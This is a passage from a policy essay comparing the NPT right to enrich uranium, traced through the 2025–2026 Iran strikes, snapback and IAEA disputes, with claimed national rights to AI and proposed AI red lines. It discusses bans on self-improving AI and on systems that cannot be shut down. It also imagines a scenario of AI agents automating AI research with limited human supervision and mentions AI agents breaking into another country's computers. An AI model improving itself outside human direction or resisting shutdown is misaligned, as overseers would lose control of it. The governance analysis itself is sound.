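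The state best placed to bring the question to court would have a clean record and a real grievance. Brazil and Japan have good records, but they already enrich and nobody is trying to stop them. South Korea and Saudi Arabia want to enrich, but they are seeking permission from the United States and have no reason to antagonise it by going to court. Iran has the strongest grievance, but its record would make it the easiest for judges to rule against.

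## 2025 and 2026: strikes on Iran and the demand for zero enrichment

No government has asked a court whether Iran may enrich uranium. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and in February 2026 they began a war with Iran that had not formally ended by December. The fighting did not change what Article IV means, but governments now also disagree about Security Council resolution 2231 and whether the Council's earlier order for Iran to stop enriching is in force again.

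### From 3.67% to 60%

President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, including penalties on foreign companies that traded with Iran. Iran kept to the deal's main limits for another year. It passed the deal's 3.67% ceiling on enrichment in July 2019, reached 20% in January 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April. Von Hippel and Mousavian, who support a Gulf enrichment consortium, describe this as a step-by-step response to the sanctions in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026).

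Iran could defend these steps on paper. It had said in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, and the NPT sets no limit on enrichment levels. But its only power reactor runs on uranium enriched to about 4.5%, so it had little civilian use for 60% material. The stock was useful mainly as something Iran could offer to give up. That was a risky way to bargain, because the offer was valuable only if the material was close to weapons-grade, and holding such material gave other governments a reason to doubt that the programme was peaceful. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA estimate in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons.

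### The finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, as it had in 2005. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 of the 35 in favour. Iran responded by announcing that it would open a new enrichment site.

The finding in the Board's resolution, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns nuclear material and activities that Iran had not declared at three locations, and Iran's failure since 2019 to explain them. The agency had concluded that the locations were part of a secret programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from the programme at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018. The Board mentioned the 60% uranium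 only in the preamble, as a serious concern, and did not say that enriching to 60% was itself a breach. A supporter of the conditional reading can still rely on the finding, since on that reading a safeguards breach weakens the right to enrich.

Von Hippel and Mousavian object that the IAEA had already declared these issues closed in December 2015. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, rejected a similar complaint from Iran in October 2026, according to the Persian version of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). He wrote that the recent resolutions concern possible undeclared material the agency has identified since 2020. That is a good answer, because closing the earlier issues in 2015 could not have settled questions that arose later. Iran's defenders are still right that most of the underlying work was more than 20 years old.

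The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the first bombs fell, so the strikes cannot explain the conduct that the Board condemned. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) wrongly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed sites. The Board's June 2025 text "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance, while its resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only "recalls" them.

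### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, while the United States and Iran were negotiating. American forces bombed three facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending co-operation with the agency. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

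None of the three readings of Article IV authorises one state to bomb another's plants. Supporters of the narrow reading say that governments may press a state to stop enriching, and Perkovich's conditional reading leaves enforcement to the Security Council. The UN Charter allows force only with the Council's authorisation or in self-defence, and the Council had not authorised these strikes. Israel and the United States could argue that they were preventing a future nuclear attack, but the usual standard for striking first is an imminent threat. The Board had reported gaps in what inspectors knew, which fall far short of showing such a threat.

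Iran says the strikes violated its right to peaceful nuclear energy. Its better argument comes from the UN Charter, which protects a country from attack whether or not it is entitled to enrich. An IAEA (2025) report cites two resolutions of the agency's member states that describe any armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" as a violation of the Charter, international law and the agency's statute, but do not list the NPT. Under that wording, an attacker could still claim that a particular facility was not peaceful.

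### Are the old Security Council orders back?

Under the snapback procedure in resolution 2231, any participant in the 2015 deal could notify the Security Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The earlier resolutions would then apply again unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them terminated. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back with its veto, and Russia and China could not use theirs to stop it.

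France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later Russia and China proposed allowing talks to continue until 18 April 2026, but nine members voted against and two abstained, Middle East Eye reported. Britain's ambassador said after voting that her country wanted a solution that preserved "Iran's right to a civil nuclear program", according to Iran International, but she did not say whether that included enrichment.

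In the Western view, the six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 have applied again since 28 September 2025, including the order to suspend all enrichment. Iran, Russia and China dispute this. In a joint letter to Grossi published by Iran's state news agency (IRNA, 2025), their ambassadors called the European action "legally and procedurally flawed" because the three European countries had violated their own commitments. A second letter, the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 October 2025* (2025), said that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October and that Grossi's mandate to report under it had ended.

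The date comes from paragraph 8 of the resolution, which ends all its provisions ten years after the deal's formal adoption (reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Read alone, paragraph 8 supports Iran, but under paragraph 9 the provisions do not end if the earlier resolutions have already come back into force. If snapback was valid, it took effect three weeks before the deadline, so paragraph 8 never applied. The dispute is therefore about whether the three European governments were entitled to start the process.

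China told the Council that its members had never reached a consensus on whether the Europeans could invoke snapback, according to a United Nations transcript. This is the weakest of the opponents' arguments, because the procedure exists to work without consensus. Russia argued at another meeting that the sanctions resolutions lost their force in 2015 and that the Council has taken no new decision since, according to a second United Nations transcript. But no new decision was necessary, because the Council had decided in 2015 that the old resolutions would return if a participant complained and the Council did not vote to keep them terminated.

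Iran has a better argument, based on the Europeans' own conduct. According to the United Nations record, it told the Council that the Europeans had no legal standing because they had failed for years to meet their obligations. After 2018 they could not deliver most of the trade Iran had expected, and in October 2023 they kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift. The International Court of Justice supplied a principle for such cases when it said in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that a party which does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship.

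The Europeans reply that Iran had by then far exceeded the deal's limits. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, Britain told the Council that the Europeans had acted "in full accordance" with resolution 2231 and that more than 60 IAEA reports had documented Iran's escalation. Iran regards its escalation as a lawful response to the American withdrawal.

The Trump administration had already tried to use snapback in August 2020, but most of the Council, including the three Europeans, refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal. The Europeans never left it. The resolution lets any participant use snapback if it believes another has seriously failed to meet its commitments, and does not require the complaining state to have a perfect record. On the text, the Western case is therefore stronger. The Namibia principle still gives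 Iran a respectable argument, and nobody has the authority to rule on it. A Western veto would stop the Council from declaring that the old resolutions are no longer in force, and a Russian or Chinese veto would stop it from confirming that they are.

Governments therefore act on their own interpretations. Russia and China blocked the Council's programme of work for March 2026 because it included a briefing by the sanctions committee. The IAEA Board sided with Western governments in June 2026, when it cited Iran's "obligation" under resolution 1737 to suspend all enrichment. The Board has no power to interpret Security Council resolutions for other states, so its statement shows only what a majority of its members think.

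Iran's legal duty on enrichment depends on whether the resolutions are still in force. If they are, the UN Charter requires Iran to suspend enrichment, whatever Article IV protects. If they ended in October 2025, Iran must still honour its safeguards agreement, but no UN order requires it to stop enriching. Even on the Western view that the resolutions remain in force, the duty is only to suspend enrichment, so permanent zero enrichment would need Iran's consent.

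### A second war and a short memorandum

Inspections nearly restarted before the dispute over snapback worsened. On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors would return. On 20 November, the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stock and its compliance with the Security Council's resolutions. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement that day in response to the vote.

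The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva in February 2026, and Grossi advised them on verification. On 27 February the mediator, Oman's foreign minister, said in a television interview that the two sides had made "substantial progress". He said Iran was willing to stop producing highly enriched uranium and to dilute its stockpile. The United States and Israel attacked the next day and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They struck nuclear sites again during the war, and an attack on 29 March badly damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

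The Omani minister's statement does not prove that a deal was close. Mediators have reasons to sound hopeful, and an offer to stop making highly enriched uranium would still have left Iran enriching at lower levels. But this was the second time in nine months that Iran had been attacked during negotiations, and Iranian officials have since treated protection from another attack as a condition of any agreement.

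A ceasefire followed in April. Trump and Pezeshkian then signed a memorandum of understanding, which the IAEA dates to 17 June. American officials had read the draft to journalists, and AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the draft would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. According to the IAEA's summary, the two governments would decide what to do with the enriched uranium in a final agreement, and one option was to dilute it inside Iran under the agency's supervision.

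The memorandum lasted three weeks before Trump declared it over on 8 July. On 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that Washington had stopped carrying out all its commitments and that Iran was taking steps in return. The two sides fell out over control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). In early September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in a week and Iran struck American targets in Jordan (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In mid-November an American aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, and Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian attacks.

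### The Board reports Iran to the Council

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board did so within five months of its 2005 finding, but took 15 months after its 2025 finding. In a statement to the Board, published by the UK Government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments that drafted the September 2026 resolution said members had repeatedly deferred the report to give Iran time to change course.

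| Date | The Board's decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance and deferred the report | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the finding and deferred the report again | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Asked Grossi to report Iran to the Security Council and the General Assembly | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia, China and Niger voted against the September resolution. The rise in support since 2025 may partly reflect changes in the Board's membership, which rotates each autumn. But the same states sat on the Board in June and September 2026, so the last two votes suggest that a couple of governments lost patience.

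The report has little practical effect. If snapback was valid, the Council's old order and sanctions already apply. If it was not, Russia or China could veto a resolution to restore them, as they could any other new measure. The governments that drafted the Board's resolution said it served "one narrow purpose", to carry out the Board's duty under the statute.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said there was no basis for a referral "because Iran has not been in non-compliance", according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). He argued that the supposed violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. The 2025 finding came before the attacks, so they cannot explain it. His argument is stronger for the newer complaint, that inspectors have not seen Iran's declared uranium since June 2025. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that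 the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally inapplicable and impossible in practice.

Iran has not sent the agency an inventory. Bombed buildings may well be dangerous to enter, but that does not explain the missing inventory. Von Hippel and Mousavian suggest a more likely reason, which is that Iran fears Israel and the United States would use information from inspections to choose targets. That is a serious concern for a government under attack, but the safeguards agreement makes no exception for it. Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant in September and October 2026. In November, its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said they could visit the damaged sites only after the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

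The strikes thus reduced both Iran's ability to enrich uranium and outside knowledge of its stockpile. Before them, the IAEA could estimate the 60% stock to a tenth of a kilogram. It now believes that more than 200 kg remain at one site and cannot verify the rest. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants. But Iran would need only one cascade of 175 advanced centrifuges to finish enriching the 60% stock, and a cascade is much easier to hide than an industrial plant.

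### What each side is asking for

The US vice-president, JD Vance, said that Iran must limit enrichment for the war to end. A senior Iranian official involved in the indirect talks responded in October 2026, in remarks to Reuters carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. He said that American recognition of Iran's right to enrich was a "red line" on which Tehran would show no flexibility, but that the parameters of enrichment could be discussed later.

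Washington's demand has shifted. In June 2025 it wanted zero enrichment, and in May 2026 Trump said that Iran could enrich after a moratorium. In October, according to The Korea Times' *Iran will not abandon uranium enrichment or hand over its uranium*, Washington asked for "meaningful" reductions in capacity, which implies that some capacity would remain. By 21 November it was insisting on written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, Hindustan Times reported. The exact wording is uncertain because that report relies on another outlet's quote from an unnamed source.

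| Issue | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Right to enrich | Washington must recognise it | Written guarantees that Iran will not resume enrichment |
| Level and scale | Negotiable, but not now | Deep cuts in October, no enrichment by November |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | Dilution is possible, but the material stays in Iran | A clear roadmap and written guarantees for eliminating it |
| Inspections of damaged sites | After the war has ended and Iran's conditions are met | Without delay, as the Board demanded |

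The two governments also disagree about what to discuss first. Iran's parliamentary speaker said in November that talks could not proceed until the United States had met seven conditions. The conditions listed by ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, include an end to the American naval blockade, sanctions relief, the release of frozen funds and a formal declaration that the war is over. None of the listed conditions mentions enrichment. Araghchi said on 29 November that there was no progress to report, and on 1 December Qatar, which mediates with Pakistan, reported only that contacts were continuing.

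### Treaty or trust?

The dispute over Article IV explains only a small part of this deadlock. The June memorandum collapsed over shipping. Washington has also agreed that Saudi Arabia and South Korea may work towards enrichment, so it objects to enrichment in Iran specifically, rather than in every state without nuclear weapons. Von Hippel and Mousavian see no economic case for a programme as small as Iran's, because four large suppliers can enrich uranium more cheaply. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, defended enrichment in October as the starting point of any nuclear industry, which is an argument about national standing and independence more than about fuel.

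A legal ruling would probably not change the position of the United States or Iran. If a court held that Iran may enrich under safeguards, the United States would still worry about a state that has hidden nuclear work before and now has enough uranium for several bombs where inspectors cannot see it. If the court held that Iran may not enrich, Iran would still be reluctant to surrender the uranium to governments that have attacked it twice during negotiations. In November, Araghchi asked "What is the point of reaching an agreement today" if the other side breaks it two months later.

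Distrust also helps explain why both sides care so much about the principle. When the 2015 deal failed, neither had a settled legal position to fall back on. Recognition of a right to enrich would give Iran a claim that survives even if an American president withdraws from the next agreement. Written guarantees against future enrichment would likewise protect Washington's position after any agreed limits expire.

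Iran's 60% uranium is the most urgent danger, but it may be the easiest to negotiate about. Iran has said that it could dilute the material, and in June dilution was the least the United States would accept. Diluting it to 3.67% would lengthen the time a single cascade needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from about seven weeks to about two years. Neither government would have to change its reading of Article IV to accept this. But Iran would give up its main bargaining asset in exchange for sanctions waivers that Washington could withdraw in a day.

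A moratorium might also be possible, since Iran's main plants are in ruins and for some years it would lose little by pausing. Iran could say it was choosing not to use its right, which is how the UAE's defenders describe that country's promise. A permanent renunciation would be much harder to present that way.

UN sanctions would need similar care. If Western governments insisted that the Council lift the restored sanctions, Iran, Russia and China would have to accept that those sanctions were in force. The Council could avoid this by ending the old resolutions "to the extent that they remain in force", which would let both sides keep their view of whether the sanctions returned in September 2025.

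## Claims of a right to develop AI, and the red lines proposed

No AI treaty yet contains a provision like Article IV of the NPT, but some governments have begun to claim rights to AI, mostly in non-binding texts.

### What governments have claimed

China made the plainest claim to a right to develop AI. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) proposes that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also asks governments to share knowledge, help developing countries and make AI available on open-source terms. President Xi Jinping announced the initiative in Beijing in October 2023, and China sent it to the UN Secretary-General within days (United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent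 Representative of China* (2023)).

Like Article IV, this passage contains a right, a demand for equal treatment and a call for exchange. China attached no condition to the right itself, though elsewhere in the Initiative it calls for AI to remain "under human control" and proposes testing systems according to their risk. The Initiative is one government's proposal and creates no legal duties, even for China.

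China called the right to develop AI "equal", which is a weaker claim than "inalienable". Countries would still have equal rights if they all accepted the same ban on some kind of AI, but not if the ban exempted the United States. China could therefore accept a universal red line without contradicting its own text. Iran would find it harder to reconcile a universal ban on enrichment with its own claims.

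China built on the Initiative in July 2025 by publishing an action plan and proposing a world AI co-operation organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai. That month the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Brazil and India, spoke of every country's right to benefit from AI and to write its own rules for it.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the March resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and China drafted the July one on capacity-building. In both, the Assembly asked states to help developing countries gain access to AI. In March it also asked states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It did not declare a right to develop AI in either resolution, and both are only recommendations.

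More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration is also non-binding. In it, the governments noted a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI resources and set no red lines.

The Assembly had meanwhile created a regular forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which United Nations (2026) describes as open to all governments. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that does not commit any government to anything. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had named red lines as one of four priorities, IISD reports. The co-chairs saw convergence on four other broad subjects: AI's promise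 and risks, the gaps between countries, human rights, and international co-operation (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). On the gaps between countries, they called access to "relevant technologies and resources" essential but did not call it a right. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. It contains no right to develop AI. Its parties must consider whether to ban uses they think incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but each decides for itself.

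There is no binding right to develop AI, and none of these texts calls such a right inalienable. A government that wanted to use that word could cite the UN General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, which calls the right to development "an inalienable human right". That declaration isn't binding either, and the United States cast the only vote against it. It also describes a right of persons and peoples to take part in development, so a claim to any particular technology would need further argument, much as a claim to centrifuges does when the Non-Proliferation Treaty refers only to "nuclear energy".

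For now, a state hardly needs to claim a right to build AI, because no general rule of international law forbids developing it. The claim is mainly useful against suppliers who refuse to sell, and could become useful against a future ban.

### The call for red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on AI red lines by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage this *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which now has over 300 prominent signatories. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that the signatories include senior scientists in China and staff of the leading American AI companies, but not those companies' chief executives.

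By late November 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement. On 23 November Guterres was still asking them to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

The organisers give examples of red lines but do not endorse any specific one. Some of the examples would forbid a use of AI, and others would forbid building certain systems at all.

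| Example | What governments would prohibit | Stage affected |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Use |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Deployment and use |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Systems that help people develop such weapons | Deployment |
| Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Release |
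| Self-improvement | Systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | Development and deployment |
| Termination | Systems that nobody could shut down at once after losing control of them | Development |

A state can accept the ban on AI launch authority and still develop any model it likes. The last two examples restrict research, so a claimed right to develop AI would conflict directly with them. The ban on self-improvement is probably the closest to the enrichment dispute, because AI that helps to design better AI has obvious civilian value and dangers. The organisers do not specify who could authorise it. If a company manager could, the red line would prevent very little. Some governments would object to needing an international body's approval, on the grounds that they should not need a licence to exercise a right.

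The cyberattack example could also conflict with China's request for open-source AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them. A government might describe this as sharing technology or as an uncontrolled release.

The organisers say little about what development would be permitted. They present red lines as a way to prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue", but don't say who would decide what is safe. They also offer no counterpart to the NPT's promise of technology exchange. This may be deliberate, since they regard red lines as the minimum that rival states can agree on, and such a promise would give those states more to argue about. But without it, a country with little AI of its own has no material reason to sign, other than a share in the safety.

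Autonomous weapons are an early test, because governments have discussed them for years. On 21 November 2026 states meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

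### Draft treaties that would cap AI

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until developers can proceed safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would restrict AI research and the computing used to train models.

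The draft's main limit is numerical, as in the 2015 Iran deal, and applies to the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit.

Owners would also have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of chip widely used for AI. The two limits fit together. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and in practice training might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen of them would then manage 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second and need about five years to reach the cap:

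10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

An unregistered cluster of the permitted size would therefore be a slow way to cheat, although someone could try to link several. Better training methods could also give developers a more capable model from the same number of operations, so the cap would have to fall over time. Each reduction could restart an argument about what states may do.

The draft's provisions on development are more definite than the Global Call's. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could train small models without monitoring. But almost all the powerful existing systems are American or Chinese. A country that had hoped to catch up might object that the agreement preserved the American and Chinese lead, as states without enrichment plants object to rules that favour states with them. A good reply today is that the cap would restrain the leaders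 most, since few other countries train anything near it. That reply would become weaker as computing got cheaper and the cap began to stop projects that more countries could afford.

A 2023 open letter by researchers and campaigners outlined a treaty that would offer these countries more. Its signatories also wanted computing limits, but they proposed shared access to safe models over the internet, an idea similar to the nuclear fuel bank. Such access would be more useful to a hospital that wants AI to read scans than to a government that wants its own AI industry.

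### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in late September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They did not agree on what to call it. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). China's foreign ministry later said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

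Experts thought the United States and China were more likely to set up a way of reporting AI accidents than to agree on AI governance. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger for a report is an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. Each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

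In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version would allow an AI system to choose individual targets once an operation had started.

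Xi's own statement was broader and vaguer. He said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

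These are useful steps between rivals, and a hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But neither government has accepted a limit on which AI systems it may develop. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why the two governments were able to reach it.

### The chip controls

The American company Nvidia designs most of the best chips for training large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced chips to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Chinese buyer cannot easily turn to another supplier. The United States set these rules alone, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group can act only by consensus.

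By November 2026 the best chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, which Bessent described as Nvidia's second tier. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, where they could rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Their complaint that the United States is denying other countries development in the name of security fits the Initiative's earlier language about exclusive groups and coercive measures.

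The complaint has a weaker legal basis than Iran's. Iran can cite a treaty in which suppliers undertook to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange", and no AI treaty contains such a promise. China complained to the World Trade Organization about the controls in December 2022. The United States answered that they concern national security, which it says is not a matter for trade judges, and no panel has ruled.

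The complaint has more force politically. Nuclear suppliers could at least tell a state that it did not need centrifuges because it could buy fuel. The nearest equivalent to buying fuel in AI is renting computing power, which the November rules also restrict. Suppliers also told Iran that it could improve its position by answering inspectors' questions. The United States has published no comparable steps that would restore China's access to the best chips.

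American officials give competitive reasons as well as security ones. Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead. If keeping the lead is the security measure, China cannot earn access through good behaviour. A defender of the controls can reply that no government has to arm a rival, and that an army can also use chips sold for a chatbot. That justifies the refusal reasonably well, but a defender who argues this way concedes China's point that the controls are meant to hold the country back.

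In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups for sales of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, most countries faced caps, and China and Russia were among those almost entirely excluded. The Trump administration withdrew the scheme that May in favour of individual deals. It later approved large sales to companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with security and reporting conditions. As with enrichment, a buyer's terms now depend heavily on what it can offer Washington.

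The controls may also be encouraging China to do without American chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own industry, though he thought that industry was "probably many years behind". If China catches up, the United States will lose its influence over Chinese AI. Any treaty that relied on counting chips would also need access to Chinese factories' records, which would be more likely if China had helped write the rules.

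### Access first, or limits first?

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for developing countries. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns that most of them cannot yet build or govern AI and may come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. It wants the benefits of AI to be shared and the rules to be written by more than a few large economies. Participants at the Geneva session called more concretely for investment in computing power, data and skills.

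The best argument for settling access first is that a country gives up its main leverage if it accepts AI limits before it has any AI. It also has reason to doubt that the leading states will become more generous once they have what they want. Many states without nuclear weapons think they received too little in return for agreeing not to build them.

Those who want limits first reply that some harms could occur before AI is fairly distributed. An engineered disease or an AI system beyond anyone's control would reach countries that never had a data centre. The organisers of the Global Call argue that delay makes effective action harder, both technically and politically. Access to AI can also be impossible to reverse, since a government can stop delivering reactor fuel but cannot retrieve a published model. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records that some participants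 in consultations around the Geneva session said certain AI systems are incompatible with human rights and that governments should prohibit them or impose moratoriums. These participants also wanted affected communities to help draw the lines.

The two demands conflict less than they seem to, because most of what developing countries ask for is far from any proposed red line. Skills, data and modest computing power would not let a country build a self-improving system. The demands do conflict in the case of the few states that could train the most advanced models, and over publishing those models openly.

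So far, the leading powers have resisted limits more than states that lack access have. In 2026, Brazil and Mexico, which had both sought more generous nuclear terms in 1967, were among seven countries that proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. Activists blamed the United States and Russia for the weak result. That pattern could change if governments proposed a cap on training, because a cap would restrict what a country may build as well as how it fights.

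## Writing an AI red line where states claim a right to the technology

No treaty yet contains both an AI red line and a right to AI. The invented agreement below takes its subject from the self-improvement example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines and its structure from the NPT.

> 1. No Party shall develop, or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to develop, an AI system that improves itself without human direction.
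> 2. Nothing in this Agreement shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right of all Parties to research, develop and use artificial intelligence for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with paragraph 1.
> 3. All Parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for the peaceful use of artificial intelligence.

Many governments could sign this text. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many decision makers already treat AI self-improvement as a red line. The text's second and third paragraphs reassure states that fear losing access to the technology.

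The difficulty is in the phrases "improves itself" and "without human direction". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres can together produce this kind of improvement, without any one program rewriting its own code, so long as the gains from one round help to produce the next. The process becomes autonomous when AI systems do much of the work with limited human direction. The paper says any definition must specify how much people are involved, and where, but the invented clause specifies neither.

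### A science project near the line

Suppose a government trains a very large model to design materials and predict epidemics. AI agents do much of the research on the model. Each month they test 5,000 changes to the training method and adopt the 100 that work best. Human staff set annual goals, control the budget and read a monthly summary. When a new version of the model is ready, it replaces the agents that built it.

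Someone who reads the agreement broadly would call the project lawful, because its purpose is civil, people chose its goals, and paragraph 2 protects research as well as use. The agreement does not mention automated research, and this reader would take that as permission, as Russia does with the NPT's silence on enrichment levels. On this reading, a supplier that refused to sell chips to the project would be violating paragraph 3.

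A reader who treats the right as conditional would ask for evidence that the staff can reject the agents' changes and sometimes do. If the government kept inspectors out, this reader would say that the government could no longer rely on paragraph 2. The text gives that view little support because it contains no duty to accept inspection. The reader would have to derive that duty from the words "in conformity with paragraph 1", much as Perkovich connected Iran's safeguards breaches to the ban on weapons.

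On a narrow reading, the right would cover models for materials and medicine, which the government could develop with human researchers, but not the automation of AI research. In automated research, AI agents already do nearly all the work, and the government could stop supervising them in an afternoon. By comparison, a large enrichment plant would need about five days to produce enough uranium for a bomb, and inspectors would at least find material missing.

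| How the project runs | Broad reader | Conditional reader | Narrow reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every change | Lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Staff set the goals, and inspectors can see the records | Lawful | Lawful if the records show real supervision | Outside the right |
| Staff set the goals, and inspectors see nothing | Lawful | The state cannot rely on the right | Outside the right |
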